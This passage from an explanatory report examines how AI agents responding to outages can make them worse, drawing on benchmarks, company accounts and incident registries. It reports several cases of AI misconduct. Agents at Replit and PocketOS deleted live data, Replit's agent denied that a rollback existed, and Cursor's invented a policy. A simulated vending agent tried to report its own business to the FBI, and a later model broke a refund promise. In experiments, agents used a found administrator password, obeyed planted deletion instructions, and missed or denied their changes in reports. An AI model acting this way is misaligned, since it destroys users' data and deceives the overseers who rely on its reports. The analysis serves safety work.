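The method works only if every change is reversible. STRATUS therefore rejects commands it cannot undo or replaces them with reversible ones. If an agent tries to delete a file, for instance, STRATUS moves the file to a backup disk instead. A similar rule might have blocked Kiro's reported deletion at Amazon.

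Chen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, severity after a completed or reversed repair never exceeds its level when STRATUS first detected the failure. The proof is by induction over STRATUS's steps, none of which leaves severity higher than before. Reading the system's state does not change it, STRATUS keeps a repair only if severity has not risen, and reversing a rejected repair restores the previous state.

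The proof assumes that the system changes only when an agent changes it, but many outages get worse on their own. If a cascade spreads while the agent is working, STRATUS may reverse a useful repair because severity rose for another reason. If severity drops because traffic happens to fall, it may keep a harmful repair. Undoing a change also doesn't necessarily undo its effects. When AWS restored DynamoDB's address, the backlog remained, and a rollback can't recall an email that a customer has read. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult, particularly when an action affects something outside the system.

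The guarantee also covers only what the formula measures, which doesn't include lost data. An agent that restored yesterday's backup over a day's orders might clear every alert and lower the severity, and STRATUS would keep the change unless its rules classified the command as destructive. The guarantee also applies only after a repair has ended. Customers still experience a peak of 30 during the repair, although the agent can run at most 20 commands before the check.

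On the benchmarks ITBench and AIOpsLab, STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many problems as the best rival agents. The result held with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3, all now old models. Chen and colleagues credit the agent's ability to undo a failed repair and try again, which lets it attempt ambitious repairs.

The SREGym results are more mixed. STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 had the highest repair rate without noise. Clark and colleagues also attribute this to undoing and retrying. With noise, its rate fell from 78.5 to 61.1 percent, while Claude Code's barely changed. STRATUS often ran out of time in the noisy tests. Unrelated alerts may also have distorted its comparison of severity before and after a repair, though the published results don't show whether they did.

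### The vending machine and the FBI

An experiment outside computer operations shows how badly an agent can go wrong when it has no one reliable to ask. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the company Andon Labs had language models run a simulated vending machine business. Each agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, ordered stock by email and told a helper to fill the machine.

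In its worst run, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly assumed that an order had already arrived, so its attempts to restock the machine failed. It eventually decided to close the business, which the simulation did not allow. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, the agent tried to report it to the FBI as a cybercrime.

The delivery had not failed, so there was no original fault to make worse. The agent only needed to wait and check its stock again. *Escalation* means passing a problem to a person or team with more authority or knowledge, and it is normally the cautious choice. But this agent escalated a problem that did not exist, and the people it contacted could not have helped. The same model made more money on average than the one person who tried the task, so its worst run would have been hard to predict from its average.

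That result came from an earlier generation of models. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 finished a simulated year in a harder version of the test with about $8,000 on average, so it probably did not abandon the business often. The company was instead concerned about dishonesty, because the model had promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it.

### What agents are allowed to do in practice

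Most AI systems for outages can't carry out repairs, so they can't make an outage worse with a bad one. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 published systems that use language models. Fourteen only gave advice, six could investigate but had read-only access, and two could change a system, both within strict limits.

The evidence for those two came from a user study and from test systems. Neither had been tested in a controlled comparison on a live service that measures both recovery and adverse effects, which Zhao and colleagues consider the strongest kind of trial. Without one, a company may know that its engineers like an agent but not whether outages have become shorter or less harmful. The survey excludes claims made only in marketing, so some companies may be giving agents more power than it records.

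### Amazon's triage agent

Amazon has described a read-only agent that does *triage*, the first stage of responding to an alarm, when someone decides whether the problem is real, what broke and who is affected. The agent runs on Kiro, the product that had reportedly deleted a live environment eight months earlier, and monitors the service that connects Kiro's users to AI models.

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) begins with an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when one model's answers were stalling partway through. One program opened a ticket, and another started an agent to investigate. Less than 14 minutes later, the agent had posted a diagnosis, with links to the searches behind each claim and a recommended next step. The engineer on call had to read it and decide what to do.

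The agent narrowed the diagnosis to two possibilities, a bug or a problem with how the service added capacity, which can require different remedies. That is more useful than a confident wrong answer, and it left the choice to someone who could be held responsible for it.

The agent connects to AWS accounts with read-only access, and 96.9 percent of its tool calls are reads. Somarouthu writes that the team can put controls on the rest. Even a small share of writes can matter, since a single request deleted PocketOS's database. But read-only access prevents the agent from deleting anything in the AWS accounts. The agent could still mislead the engineer, as the AI tool that relied on an outdated wiki did at Amazon's retail business.

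The team reduces that risk in several ways. The agent has 107 written playbooks, each for a particular situation, and opens one only when a ticket matches it. For difficult judgments, it asks models from three companies the same question and gathers more evidence if they disagree. This might make it less likely to stop at the first oddity, as agents tended to do in SREGym, although models from different companies can make the same mistake.

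In another investigation, an alarm seemed to show that a whole model had run out of capacity. The agent traced every error to the isolated section of the service that had handled the request and found that 96.5 percent came from two sections. Further checks found a hidden bug in a system the service depended on. Somarouthu says an engineer could have done the same work, but not on a weekend night in the middle of an incident.

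Running many agents at once can also produce duplicate reports. One fault can set off ten alarms, and ten agents may then each report it to the team responsible, just as hundreds of Waymo's cars sent separate requests for help with the same blackout. Amazon's agents share a record of what they have already escalated, which accepts a new report only if nobody has filed one for that incident. The first agent files a ticket, the other nine find it there, and the team receives only one.

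The agents also learn from each other's work, which can spread errors. When an engineer corrects an agent, the system stores the correction and gives it to every later session. The program that collected these lessons once accepted whatever text was waiting and stored raw ticket comments as established facts, so a mistake in one investigation could have influenced many others. Engineers now review the playbooks as they review code.

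Somarouthu mentions hundreds of corrections and thousands of completed investigations, but gives no rate of wrong diagnoses. Readers can't calculate one from the number of corrections, because engineers may miss errors and need to correct a recurring mistake only once. The account also appears on Kiro's website and advertises the product. It is good evidence that a company can run such an agent with limited permissions, but weaker evidence of how often engineers should believe the agent.

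### Good at reading logs, worse at causes

Anthropic uses its own model, Claude, when responding to Claude outages. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at a software conference in London in March 2026, the reliability engineer Alex Palcuie said that Claude could not do his job ("It's a no") and that his team would not be hiring if it could.

Palcuie had only praise for Claude's ability to collect evidence. On New Year's Eve, one of Anthropic's models began returning errors, and he asked Claude to investigate. Claude traced the errors to requests that each contained exactly 22 images, then found that about 200 accounts were sending them. It also found roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same period, most of them still unused, and told him that this was fraud. Palcuie said that on his own he would have reported a software bug and never called the team that handles abuse.

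Palcuie illustrates the difficulty of interpreting evidence with the example of a cache in which Claude's servers keep the results of processing the earlier part of a conversation. If the servers lose the cache, they have to process whole prompts again, which takes a lot of computing power. On the graphs, requests roughly double when the errors appear.

Claude kept concluding that more people were using the service and that Anthropic needed more servers. Palcuie had corrected it "six, seven times". The surge in requests was real, but the lost cache had caused it. Adding servers might have eased the load, but it would not have explained the loss or restored the cache. The mistake resembles those in SREGym, where agents mistook a real symptom for the cause.

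Claude will follow an instruction about this particular failure if engineers write one, but Palcuie objected that it would still confuse correlation with cause in "the other 99 situations". He also worried that new colleagues who had not seen the failure before would readily accept the explanation about capacity. Such engineers may be the least able to notice an agent's mistakes, even though they most need its help.

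Palcuie advises using the agent early and leaving the conclusion to a person. An agent can start investigating as soon as the alarm sounds and have findings ready by the time the engineer reaches a computer. It can list everything the company changed shortly before the outage. If one of those changes is easy to reverse, Palcuie thinks engineers should reverse it and see whether the errors stop, even if it is only a possible cause.

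Claude also drafts Anthropic's postmortems, but it tends to pick one root cause for an incident that had several. Palcuie's team tells it to mark anything uncertain for a person to check, and does not treat the document as official until somebody has resolved every mark. Otherwise, an agent might later read a mistaken postmortem and treat it as reliable.

Palcuie also raised Bainbridge's worry about fading skills, for which he had no solution. He said senior engineers learned from years of outages, and juniors learn on the easy ones. If agents handle those, engineers will have had less practice when a difficult outage arrives.

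Anthropic has given Claude a larger role in its systems for building and testing software. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes asking Claude late one evening why about 44 tests had stopped running. Claude traced the problem to a feature that somebody had switched on that morning. The company calls Claude its first responder for such failures. These systems are a safer place to try an agent than the service Palcuie looks after, because a mistake would mainly delay Anthropic's own engineers, at least until faulty code reached customers.

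### Should an agent respond first?

Boris Tane, a software engineer who is building a company around the idea, thinks agents should take over most on-call work. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that companies designed on-call around a shortage of human attention. They set alarms to ignore small problems to avoid waking engineers. An agent can investigate every slight rise in errors, so it may catch a fault before it grows large enough for people to notice.

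In Tane's scheme, agents investigate every alarm, close the false ones and fix what they can. They call a person only when they meet a new problem they cannot solve, and they assemble the evidence first. He wants most investigations to end with a proposed code change that an engineer can approve or reject, but he also allows automatic repairs.

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). He expects some companies to follow Tane's advice, and he thinks it will work in many cases. He worries about the difficult outage in which an agent doesn't call for help at once but tries a repair, makes things worse and tries again. By the time people get involved, they have to understand the original fault, everything the agents have changed since and what the agents may do next. He can imagine engineers fighting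 agents that keep acting on the system while the engineers try to fix it.

Hochstein thinks an agent also makes the system harder to reason about. A controller must be complex to handle many different situations, and that complexity makes its behavior harder to predict. Better models may make this worse, because more capable agents will not necessarily behave more like people.

Hochstein is making a prediction and cites no outage in which an AI agent on call did this. But ordinary automation has done something similar. AWS's automatic failover made the October 2025 outage worse, though engineers could identify the failover and turn it off as a unit. An agent that has tried four different repairs may leave four unrelated changes, and stopping the agent would not reverse them.

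Much of the disagreement is about whether an agent can tell when a problem is beyond it. Tane's plan relies on this ability, and the laboratory results are discouraging. The SREGym agents that blamed memory for a failure caused by a wrong password did not recognize that they were stuck, because they had an explanation and a repair to go with it. In CloudIR-Bench, models nearly always offered a cause, even when they had very little information. Both tests used models that companies have since improved on, and neither gave the agent a way to call an engineer, so they are only indirect evidence of how a current agent would use that option.

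STRATUS addresses part of Hochstein's objection, because people who take over from it should find a system without changes left over from failed repairs. They would still have lost the time those repairs took, and in a tightly coupled system the fault may have spread far by then.

Human responders also make mistakes, and they start later than agents do. Engineers' errors triggered many of the metastable failures in Huang's survey. If agents quickly end a hundred small outages but badly prolong one large one, customers might still be better off, depending on how large it is. To make that comparison, a company needs to know how much harm the agents' failures do, as well as how often the agents succeed.

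The first step Tane suggests is much more cautious than his long-term plan and close to what Amazon's team already does. He tells companies to pick their noisiest alarm, give an agent read-only access and have it post its findings before any engineer looks. After two weeks, he says, they should count how often an engineer reached a conclusion the agent had missed. They should also count how often the agent named the wrong cause, a count Tane does not mention, because in those cases an agent with permission to act might have started on the wrong repair.

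## What the cases share and where they differ

Only the Cursor and Waymo cases clearly meet the three-part test, and no agent deleted anything in either. The cases with deleted databases are better known, but their original faults were minor or unconfirmed. The table includes the AWS outage, which involved no AI agent, for comparison.

| Case | Original fault | What the agent could see | What it did | Harm added | How well established | Test met? |
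|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, April 2025 | Login bug | Customers' complaints | Spoke: invented a policy | Threats to cancel; few confirmed losses | Reply: well. Losses: poorly | Yes |
| Replit, July 2025 | Empty query results, cause unknown | The empty results | Acted: erased live data. Spoke: denied that a rollback existed | Temporary loss of records | Deletion: well. Fault: poorly | Only if the fault was real |
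| AWS, October 2025 (no AI agent) | Two programs emptied a database's address | Failed health checks | Acted: removed working machines | Extra connection errors | Well, in AWS's own account | Yes, but for ordinary automation |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | An unexplained "issue" | Unknown | Reportedly acted: deleted a live environment | One service down, reportedly for 13 hours | Amazon disputes the cause | Unknown |
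| Waymo, December 2025 | Substation fire and blackout | Dark signals, one junction at a time | Stopped and asked | Blocked streets; an ambulance 40 minutes late | Well, though the length of stops is confidential | Yes |
| Amazon's shopping site, March 2026 | None known | An outdated wiki page | Spoke: gave an engineer bad advice | Some part in one outage | Amazon's word only | Unknown |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Mismatched credential in a test environment | The mismatch | Acted: deleted a live disk | A weekend without current bookings | Deletion: well. Reasons: poorly | Borderline |
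| Social media accounts, November 2026 | Several separate outages | Unknown | Spoke: spread false explanations | None shown | Estimated by one firm; operators unknown | Not shown |

The facts are clearest where someone other than the agent's user kept records, as San Francisco's dispatchers did for Waymo and Railway did for PocketOS. Most of the unknowns in the table concern Amazon's two incidents, for which the only sources are Amazon and its unnamed employees.

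### Symptoms without causes

In the cases where the agent's information is public, it was usually a symptom with several possible causes. A customer's complaint about logouts could result from a bug or a policy, and an empty result could mean that the database was empty or that the query went to the wrong one.

The agents lacked information for different reasons. A Waymo at a dark signal apparently had no way of knowing that a third of the city had lost power. PocketOS's agent could probably have found out whether the test and live systems shared a disk, but by its own account it never checked. Better information would help the cars, but not an agent that doesn't check it. The agents in SREGym that blamed memory for a problem caused by a wrong password had the same weakness, since the evidence was available to them.

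### Speed and numbers

PocketOS's database was gone nine seconds after the agent's request, so nobody had time to step in. At AWS, one program moved too fast for another's safety check. Speed mattered less at Cursor, where a person could have corrected the support emails at any time, but apparently nobody at the company noticed them until a customer posted about one.

The Waymo case is the only one in which many AI agents made an outage worse by reacting alike. The cars shared one set of rules and one remote desk, whereas human drivers at a dark signal vary in how cautious they are, so they don't all stop for the same reason at the same moment. The other examples of this mechanism, such as AWS's lease renewals and VS Code's retries, come from ordinary programs.

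Identical agents can also mislead people who compare their answers. Cursor's agent reportedly gave several customers the same invented rule. Two customers who compared answers might have taken the match as confirmation, although both answers came from the same system.

### Safeguards that failed together

Railway kept PocketOS's backups on the disk that the agent deleted, and the surge of requests from Waymo's cars also slowed the hotline for reporting stuck cars. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes less obvious dependencies. For more than an hour and a half, many customers had trouble signing in to the console where they manage AWS services. Some Redshift customers could not run queries in any region, because a defect made the service check users' groups through Northern Virginia.

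Leveson and colleagues describe the same weakness in the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Its booster joints had two rubber seals, but when the first failed, it caused the second to fail too. The spare seal had also persuaded managers that a launch in cold weather was safe. Crane relied on Railway's backups in a similar way, with no recent copy anywhere else.

### Confident answers

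Cursor's customers, Lemkin and Amazon's engineer all believed a wrong answer from an AI system, which is not unusual. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of failures, attacks and demonstrated weaknesses involving AI agents. In 36 of them a person acted on what the AI had produced, and 31 of those led to real harm. People have little reason to report bad advice that did no damage, so the high proportion doesn't mean that advice from AI agents is usually harmful.

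An agent can also fail to report the damage it caused. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave AI models routine database tasks with hidden hazards. In one, a nightly sales report kept failing because five orders had negative totals, and deleting the orders was a tempting fix. In at least a fifth of the damaging trials, the agent never gave a usable report, usually because it ran out of its 15 turns. In at least 4 percent of the reports they did write, agents missed or denied the change. The models were small and much weaker than the one at PocketOS, so these percentages may not apply to current products.

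### Harm from acting and harm from waiting

Stopping to ask would have prevented the harm at Replit and PocketOS, but it caused the harm at Waymo, because a stopped car still takes up part of the road.

Leveson and colleagues use aviation to explain when stopping is safe. A sailor can safely call off a landing on an aircraft carrier because the sky around the ship is usually almost empty and the plane can go around. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing avoids one danger but may fly toward a plane taking off from a crossing runway. There have been near misses of this kind, and an individual pilot doesn't have enough information to prevent them. A Waymo that waits on a quiet street is like the plane over the carrier, but during the blackout the same rule put the cars in the airport pilot's position, where avoiding one danger could create another.

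The cases also differ in who could limit the harm. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents into 12 types of failure and finds every type among both closely supervised and more autonomous agents. What people could see, stop or undo depended heavily on how the agent was set up, not only on the model. Lemkin could press a button to restore his data. PocketOS's rental firms had not chosen the coding agent and had to wait for Railway. The patient expecting the ambulance could do nothing about the car in its way, and nobody could undo the 40-minute delay.

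### Are these normal accidents?

Several writers have argued that AI will produce more of what Perrow called normal accidents, in which small failures combine unexpectedly in a complex, tightly coupled system. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarizes Maas's 2018 version of the argument, which pointed to AI systems' complexity, opacity and speed, their designers' conflicting goals, and the race between developers. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) adds that people understand a system less well as AI takes on a broader role in it.

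The Waymo case fits the theory well. A cautious rule, a remote desk staffed for ordinary days and a shared hotline were each harmless until the blackout made them interact. With a car in a junction, there was little time to work out what was happening.

The main objection is that Perrow reserved the term "normal accident" for organizations that had tried hard to be safe. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that he set the Challenger explosion apart as a serious failure of management. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Waymo had a warning about its hotline in June, when dispatchers could not get an effective response from it, but not about a flood of requests from the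 cars. The flood was therefore arguably a normal accident, but managers already had reason to fix the dispatchers' long waits on hold.

AWS's outage fits at least as well, so an accident of this kind doesn't require an AI agent.

The cases of deleted databases mostly don't fit this pattern, because they lacked ordinary safeguards, such as separate test databases, narrower access and outside backups. Engineers can provide these without foreseeing what an agent will do. Dulac and colleagues give the example of ships, which carry lifeboats even though nobody can list every possible cause of sinking.

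Kaya and colleagues' experiments support this argument more strongly for backups than for access limits. They ran scripted mistakes, such as dropping a table, on four database systems, and the minimum backup described in each system's documentation undid every loss of protected records. In the trials with AI models, restricted permissions ended the loss of original records on two systems but barely reduced it on four others, because agents could still delete individual rows, which many jobs require. On those four, between a third and slightly over half of the remaining loss came from agents following a deletion instruction that the researchers had planted in the data, so that part of the result concerns attacks more than misread faults.

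Restricted agents also sometimes got around their limits. The researchers had left an administrator's password in a table, and one model saw it in 70 trials and used it in 20 of them. PocketOS's agent had done much the same with Crane's token.

Perrow's terms still help with PocketOS. Crane didn't know that a token for web addresses could also delete disks, which is the kind of hidden connection Perrow had in mind. Railway's new 48-hour delay loosens the coupling between a request and its consequences. Cursor's case involved little hidden connection or tight coupling, and too little is public about Amazon's incidents to classify them.

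### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, instead treats safety as a problem of control. In her theory, accidents happen when nothing adequately enforces a system's safety limits, even if no part has broken. The controls include software, operators, managers, company rules and regulators. Each level sets limits for the one below and needs feedback about whether those limits are working.

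In her account, every controller, human or automatic, needs a model of the thing it controls, and many accidents happen when that model is wrong. Her example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed in 1999. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a false signal, as engineers knew they would. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines. The legs and the software both worked as specified, but the designers had not accounted for how the two would interact.

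Most of the agents went wrong in this way. Replit's treated the database as empty, and PocketOS's treated a live disk as part of a test system. Each Waymo had accurate information about its own junction but not about the blackout or the other cars waiting for the same desk. Leveson and colleagues also mention a suggestion that accidents are most likely where several controllers share control of one process, as AWS's Enactors did.

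The theory also covers slow changes. Leveson and colleagues write that controls often weaken over time until a small event can cause a large loss. Waymo had set up its confirmation checks early in its deployment, when it presumably had far fewer cars, and was still using them when 829 of its cars drove through the blackout.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies both this approach and Perrow's to AI, objects that many efforts to make AI safer shift responsibility onto front-line developers or the people who use the tools. Amazon's phrase "user error" has that effect, but the company's remedy for the Kiro outage, mandatory peer review, is a control on the organization and not just on one engineer.

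Leveson's approach explains more of these cases than Perrow's. It covers the simple ones, which Perrow would leave to better management, and it doesn't require a part to fail. That matters for Waymo, whose cars largely did what their designers intended. Perrow's idea of coupling better explains how much time people had to intervene, and so why a person could still correct Cursor's emails but could not stop the deletion at PocketOS.

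The breadth of Leveson's theory is also a weakness. After almost any accident, an investigator can find a control that should have been stronger, so it is hard to imagine a case that would count against the theory. The theory is more useful before an accident, when engineers can ask what an agent will assume about a system and what would correct the agent if it is wrong. Outsiders can rarely do this because they don't know which approvals and limits a company has in place. Amazon has not published enough about the Kiro case to show which control failed first.

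### Why nobody can calculate a rate

Researchers can't calculate how often agents make outages worse because neither the number of outages agents have responded to nor the number they have worsened is public. Twenty worsened outages in a year would be a rate of 10 percent if agents had responded to 200 outages, but 0.01 percent if they had responded to 200,000. One Amazon team alone has reported thousands of completed investigations by its agent, so the total number of outages agents have responded to is probably large.

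Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that a rise in incident reports could come from more frequent reporting, wider use of the technology, or more frequent harm per use. If experts' plausible estimates differ by more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree at all, they advise giving no estimate and treating that as a finding. This is the right approach at present for amplification by AI agents.

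Agents that diagnose faults correctly rarely make the news, so successes are largely missing from the record. Kumar and colleagues write that "controls that hold are seldom reported", and the sources for 390 of their 487 records don't show how any safeguard performed.

Their figures also show how easily a collection of incidents can mislead. Among cases where a generative AI system acted, 54 percent of the records on fully autonomous systems involved real harm, compared with 8 percent of those on AI assistants. But 76 of the 83 records on assistants are weaknesses that researchers disclosed or demonstrated, almost always before anyone was harmed. Among attacks and failures in actual use, the figures are 30 out of 33 for autonomous systems and 6 out of 7 for assistants, which are too close to show a difference. (Kumar and colleagues' employer sells security products for agents, a conflict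 of interest they disclose.)

Databases of AI incidents can include only what becomes public or what somebody volunteers, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that the databases' dependence on the media favors large, English-speaking companies. Legal reporting duties may not solve these problems for outsiders. The European Union requires companies to report some serious AI incidents to the authorities, but according to Mengesha and colleagues, nobody has to publish the reports.

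Collections of incidents can omit the fact that a case is disputed. Wang and colleagues write that Kiro was "assigned to fix a bug", although the public evidence is an anonymous employee's remark about an "issue". The AI Incident Database lists Cursor's login system as one of two AI systems implicated in the Cursor case, which blurs the distinction between the original fault and the agent's response. A researcher looking for outages that an agent made worse would have to read the underlying reports.

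Companies hold better evidence. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends using their audit data and records of near misses, which are errors caught before they did harm. Aviation has long had a confidential system for reporting near misses.

### What the surveys count

Survey percentages mostly concern a different problem. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), a LeadDev article, describes a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies. Of these, 81 percent said their organization's use of AI coding tools had contributed to an incident or outage in the previous six months. If AI-written code breaks a working service, it causes the outage rather than making an existing one worse.

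93 percent of the leaders also said that an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of a problem's root cause, which is closer to amplification than the previous result. At least 12 percent of the leaders must therefore have seen a wrong diagnosis without reporting a recent outage linked to AI coding tools. Some of those diagnoses may have prolonged outages with other causes, but others may have concerned bugs that never reached a customer. Undo, the company behind the survey, sells debugging software and benefits if managers worry about such mistakes.

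Two other companies that sell tools for checking or debugging software have published similar figures. Qodo's *The AI Coding Paradox*, a survey of 500 American engineers and engineering leaders, reports that 89 percent of engineering organizations have had an AI-related incident in a live system. Lightrun's *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026*, a survey of 200 leaders, finds that 43 percent of AI-generated code needs manual debugging after release, even when it has passed testing.

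Undo's and Qodo's headline figures count organizations, so a company with one bad release counts as much as one with fifty. They don't measure how much longer an outage lasted because somebody followed an AI tool's wrong answer.

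## How an agent should behave in an outage it did not cause

An agent that runs into an outage usually sees a symptom but doesn't know the cause, and it still has a task to finish. Six rules, given in roughly the order the agent would need them, would help it avoid making the outage worse. Each has a drawback, and an agent that always followed them would sometimes prolong an outage it could have ended by taking more risk.

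### Check whether the fault lies elsewhere

The agent should first find out whether the fault is in the part of the system it is working on. The place where a problem shows up is often a poor guide to where the fault is. Zhao and colleagues point out that retries and queues can make a program look worse than the broken one it depends on. An agent that starts with the most alarming readings may try to repair something healthy.

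An agent can often easily check how widespread a failure is. If a download fails, the agent can test whether an unrelated site responds and read the provider's status page. A support agent with access to recent tickets can count how many other customers have reported the same symptom. Waymo's cars had no comparable way to recognize a blackout.

If the fault is in another system, the agent should normally leave it to whoever runs that system and continue any work that doesn't depend on it.

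The check causes a short delay and sometimes settles nothing. Status pages can be late or wrong, and when a company rents computing by the request, the decisive evidence may be in the provider's own systems, where a customer's agent can't read it. If the check settles nothing, the agent should treat the location of the fault as unknown and be slower to change anything.

### Limit retries, including detours

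An agent should keep to a retry budget and count every attempt to reach the same goal, including attempts through a mirror site or a different tool. If it hands work to other agents, they should share its budget. Otherwise, ten agents with three attempts each can send 30 requests to a service that is already failing.

The best supporting case is a VS Code bug that raised traffic to GitHub's credential service about tenfold, although an ordinary program, not an AI agent, sent those requests.

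An agent with a strict limit will sometimes give up just before a brief fault clears. It can lose less by saving its work and resuming after a random delay.

### Read before changing anything

Replit's agent acted on an empty query result. It might have discovered its mistake with one or two more read queries, to check which database it had connected to and to count the rows in a table it knew was in use. A similar check might have stopped PocketOS's agent.

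Every change also alters the evidence. Restarting a program may clear the memory that would have shown why it was failing, leaving less information for the next decision. Zhao and colleagues recommend that an agent keep a running record that separates facts, each with its source and time; inferences, each with its uncertainty; and proposed checks that would tell rival explanations apart. Such a record might have prompted the SREGym agents that blamed a memory shortage, when the fault was a wrong password, to make the obvious next check of trying the password.

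Reading takes time while customers wait, and a large query can do harm by adding load to a strained database. An agent should start with records the system has already written, such as logs, and count heavy queries against its retry budget.

### Make only changes it can undo

If the agent does change something, it should know beforehand how to change it back. OpenAI (2025) gives its models similar instructions in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document about how they should behave. Before an irreversible step, a model should take precautions, such as making a backup or doing a dry run, to limit the damage if its plan fails. It should also write down what it did and how to reverse it. In OpenAI's example, a user asks an assistant to delete old promotional emails, and the assistant offers to archive them instead.

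The same document tells models to act as if their actions have real effects, even when they are probably in a test. PocketOS's agent assumed that its deletion would affect only a test environment. Following this rule would have meant not relying on that assumption.

An agent should also use only the access it received for the job. A key it finds in an unrelated file may allow far more than the agent, or even the key's owner, realizes.

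If the first repair fails, the agent should reverse it before trying anything else, and after a second failure it should probably stop. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at Starkey Hearing, warns in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) that an agent can make a wrong decision worse by taking further actions based on it.

An agent should also check a repair that seems to work. Zhao and colleagues describe a payment program whose new release keeps filling its memory. Payments slow down, the checkout program retries them, and the extra traffic slows everything further. Restarting the payment program may help for a while, but the faulty release is still there. Undoing the release removes the cause, but the outage isn't over until the queues return to normal.

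Some outages need an irreversible step. If a disk is full and there is nowhere to move the files, some of them have to be deleted. The drawback of leaving that choice to a person is that the service stays down until they make it.

### Report once, to someone who can act

A useful report states when the problem began, what the agent has checked, what it has changed and what it suspects. It should go to someone who can act on it. The simulated vending-machine agent did not do this when it tried to contact the FBI. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids models from enforcing the law on their own initiative.

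Before filing a report, the agent should look for an existing one about the same fault and, if there is one, add to it, as Amazon's triage agents do. Duplicate reports take time to read and may delay the response to an unrelated emergency.

Every agent that finds a shared report may assume somebody is dealing with the problem, even if no person has read it. So a person should have to acknowledge the report within a set time. If nobody does, one agent should raise it again with someone else. San Francisco's staff had to call Waymo twice about the car blocking an ambulance.

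### Say what it does not know

Cursor's agent invented a policy and Replit's invented a limit on recovery, and in both cases "I don't know" would have been more useful. Suppose a customer writes that an app logs them out whenever they change computers. A bad reply would be:

> Your plan covers one device at a time. This security feature is working as intended. Using a second computer requires another subscription.

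A better one would be:

> I don't know yet why the app is logging you out. I can't find a one-device limit in our terms, and six other customers have reported the same thing since yesterday, so it may be a fault on our side. I've added your message to the report our engineers are looking at. If Settings shows sessions you didn't start, it would help us to know how many, and I'd recommend changing your password in case someone else has access to your account. I don't know when we'll have a fix.

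The second reply gives the customer a reason to wait and asks for the detail that would help an engineer most. It also allows for the more worrying possibility that somebody has stolen the password. But it is better only if it is true, so an agent that can't see other customers' reports must leave out the sentence about them, and one that can't reach the engineers must not claim that it has. An agent with neither kind of access can honestly send only a two-sentence reply, which a person needs to follow up.

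Admitting ignorance also has drawbacks. Some customers will find the reply unsatisfying, and an agent that hedges on questions it could have answered wastes people's time.

### When a repair is worth the risk

An agent that is probably right about a repair should still sometimes leave it alone. Suppose the repair works with probability *p* and, if it does, ends the outage *g* minutes sooner than waiting for a person would. If it fails, it adds *h* minutes. Trying it saves an average of

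*pg* − (1 − *p*)*h*

minutes, so it pays only when

*p* > *h* / (*g* + *h*).

Suppose a successful repair would shorten an outage by 30 minutes, and a failed one would lengthen it by 13 hours (780 minutes), the reported length of the Cost Explorer outage at Amazon. The repair reduces the expected length of the outage only if its chance of success is above 780/810, or about 96 percent. If the agent can undo a failed repair in 5 minutes, that threshold falls to 5/35, or about 14 percent.

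The highest repair rate in SREGym is slightly below 80 percent. An agent that is right 80 percent of the time would lose an average of 132 minutes by trying the first repair and save an average of 23 minutes by trying the second.

The threshold also depends on how soon a person could fix the problem. In the right-hand column below, an engineer is already working on it and the agent would save only 5 minutes.

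| If the repair fails | Threshold when success saves 30 minutes | Threshold when success saves 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| It costs 13 hours | 96% | 99% |
| The agent can usually undo it in 5 minutes, but one time in 20 the undo fails and the cost is 13 hours | 59% | 90% |
| The agent can always undo it in 5 minutes | 14% | 50% |

Even when an undo works 95 percent of the time, the threshold for acting is far closer to the threshold for an irreversible action than most people would guess. Operators therefore need to test the undo as well as the repair.

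The formula also shows when investigating further is worth the delay. Suppose five more minutes of investigation would raise the agent's chance of success on the 13-hour repair from 90 to 98 percent. Success would then save only 25 minutes, but the average result would improve from a loss of 51 minutes to a gain of about 9.

The calculation is too simple because it treats all failures alike. Most wrong repairs probably do little harm, and a few are disastrous. If the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time and an ordinary failure wastes 5 minutes, the repair is worthwhile as long as the chance of a 13-hour disaster is below about 3 percent. So an operator needs to know how an agent fails as well as its success rate.

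The length of an outage is a poor measure of some kinds of harm. Thirteen hours without a billing report may matter less than ten minutes without an ambulance, and there is no natural way to convert permanently lost data into minutes. The people who gain from a quick repair may also be different from those who suffer if it fails.

The most serious omission is that the agent has to estimate *p* itself. An agent may believe it has a 97 percent chance of being right when agents with that belief are right only 80 percent of the time. It will then clear the 96 percent threshold, attempt the repair, and lose more than two hours on average. Such overconfidence is plausible, given how rarely the models in CloudIR-Bench declined to guess a cause. The same error does no harm when the repair is easy to undo, since 80 percent is still far above the 14 percent threshold for those repairs. If many copies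 of one agent share the same wrong estimate, they may all attempt the same bad repair at once.

### When both stopping and acting do harm

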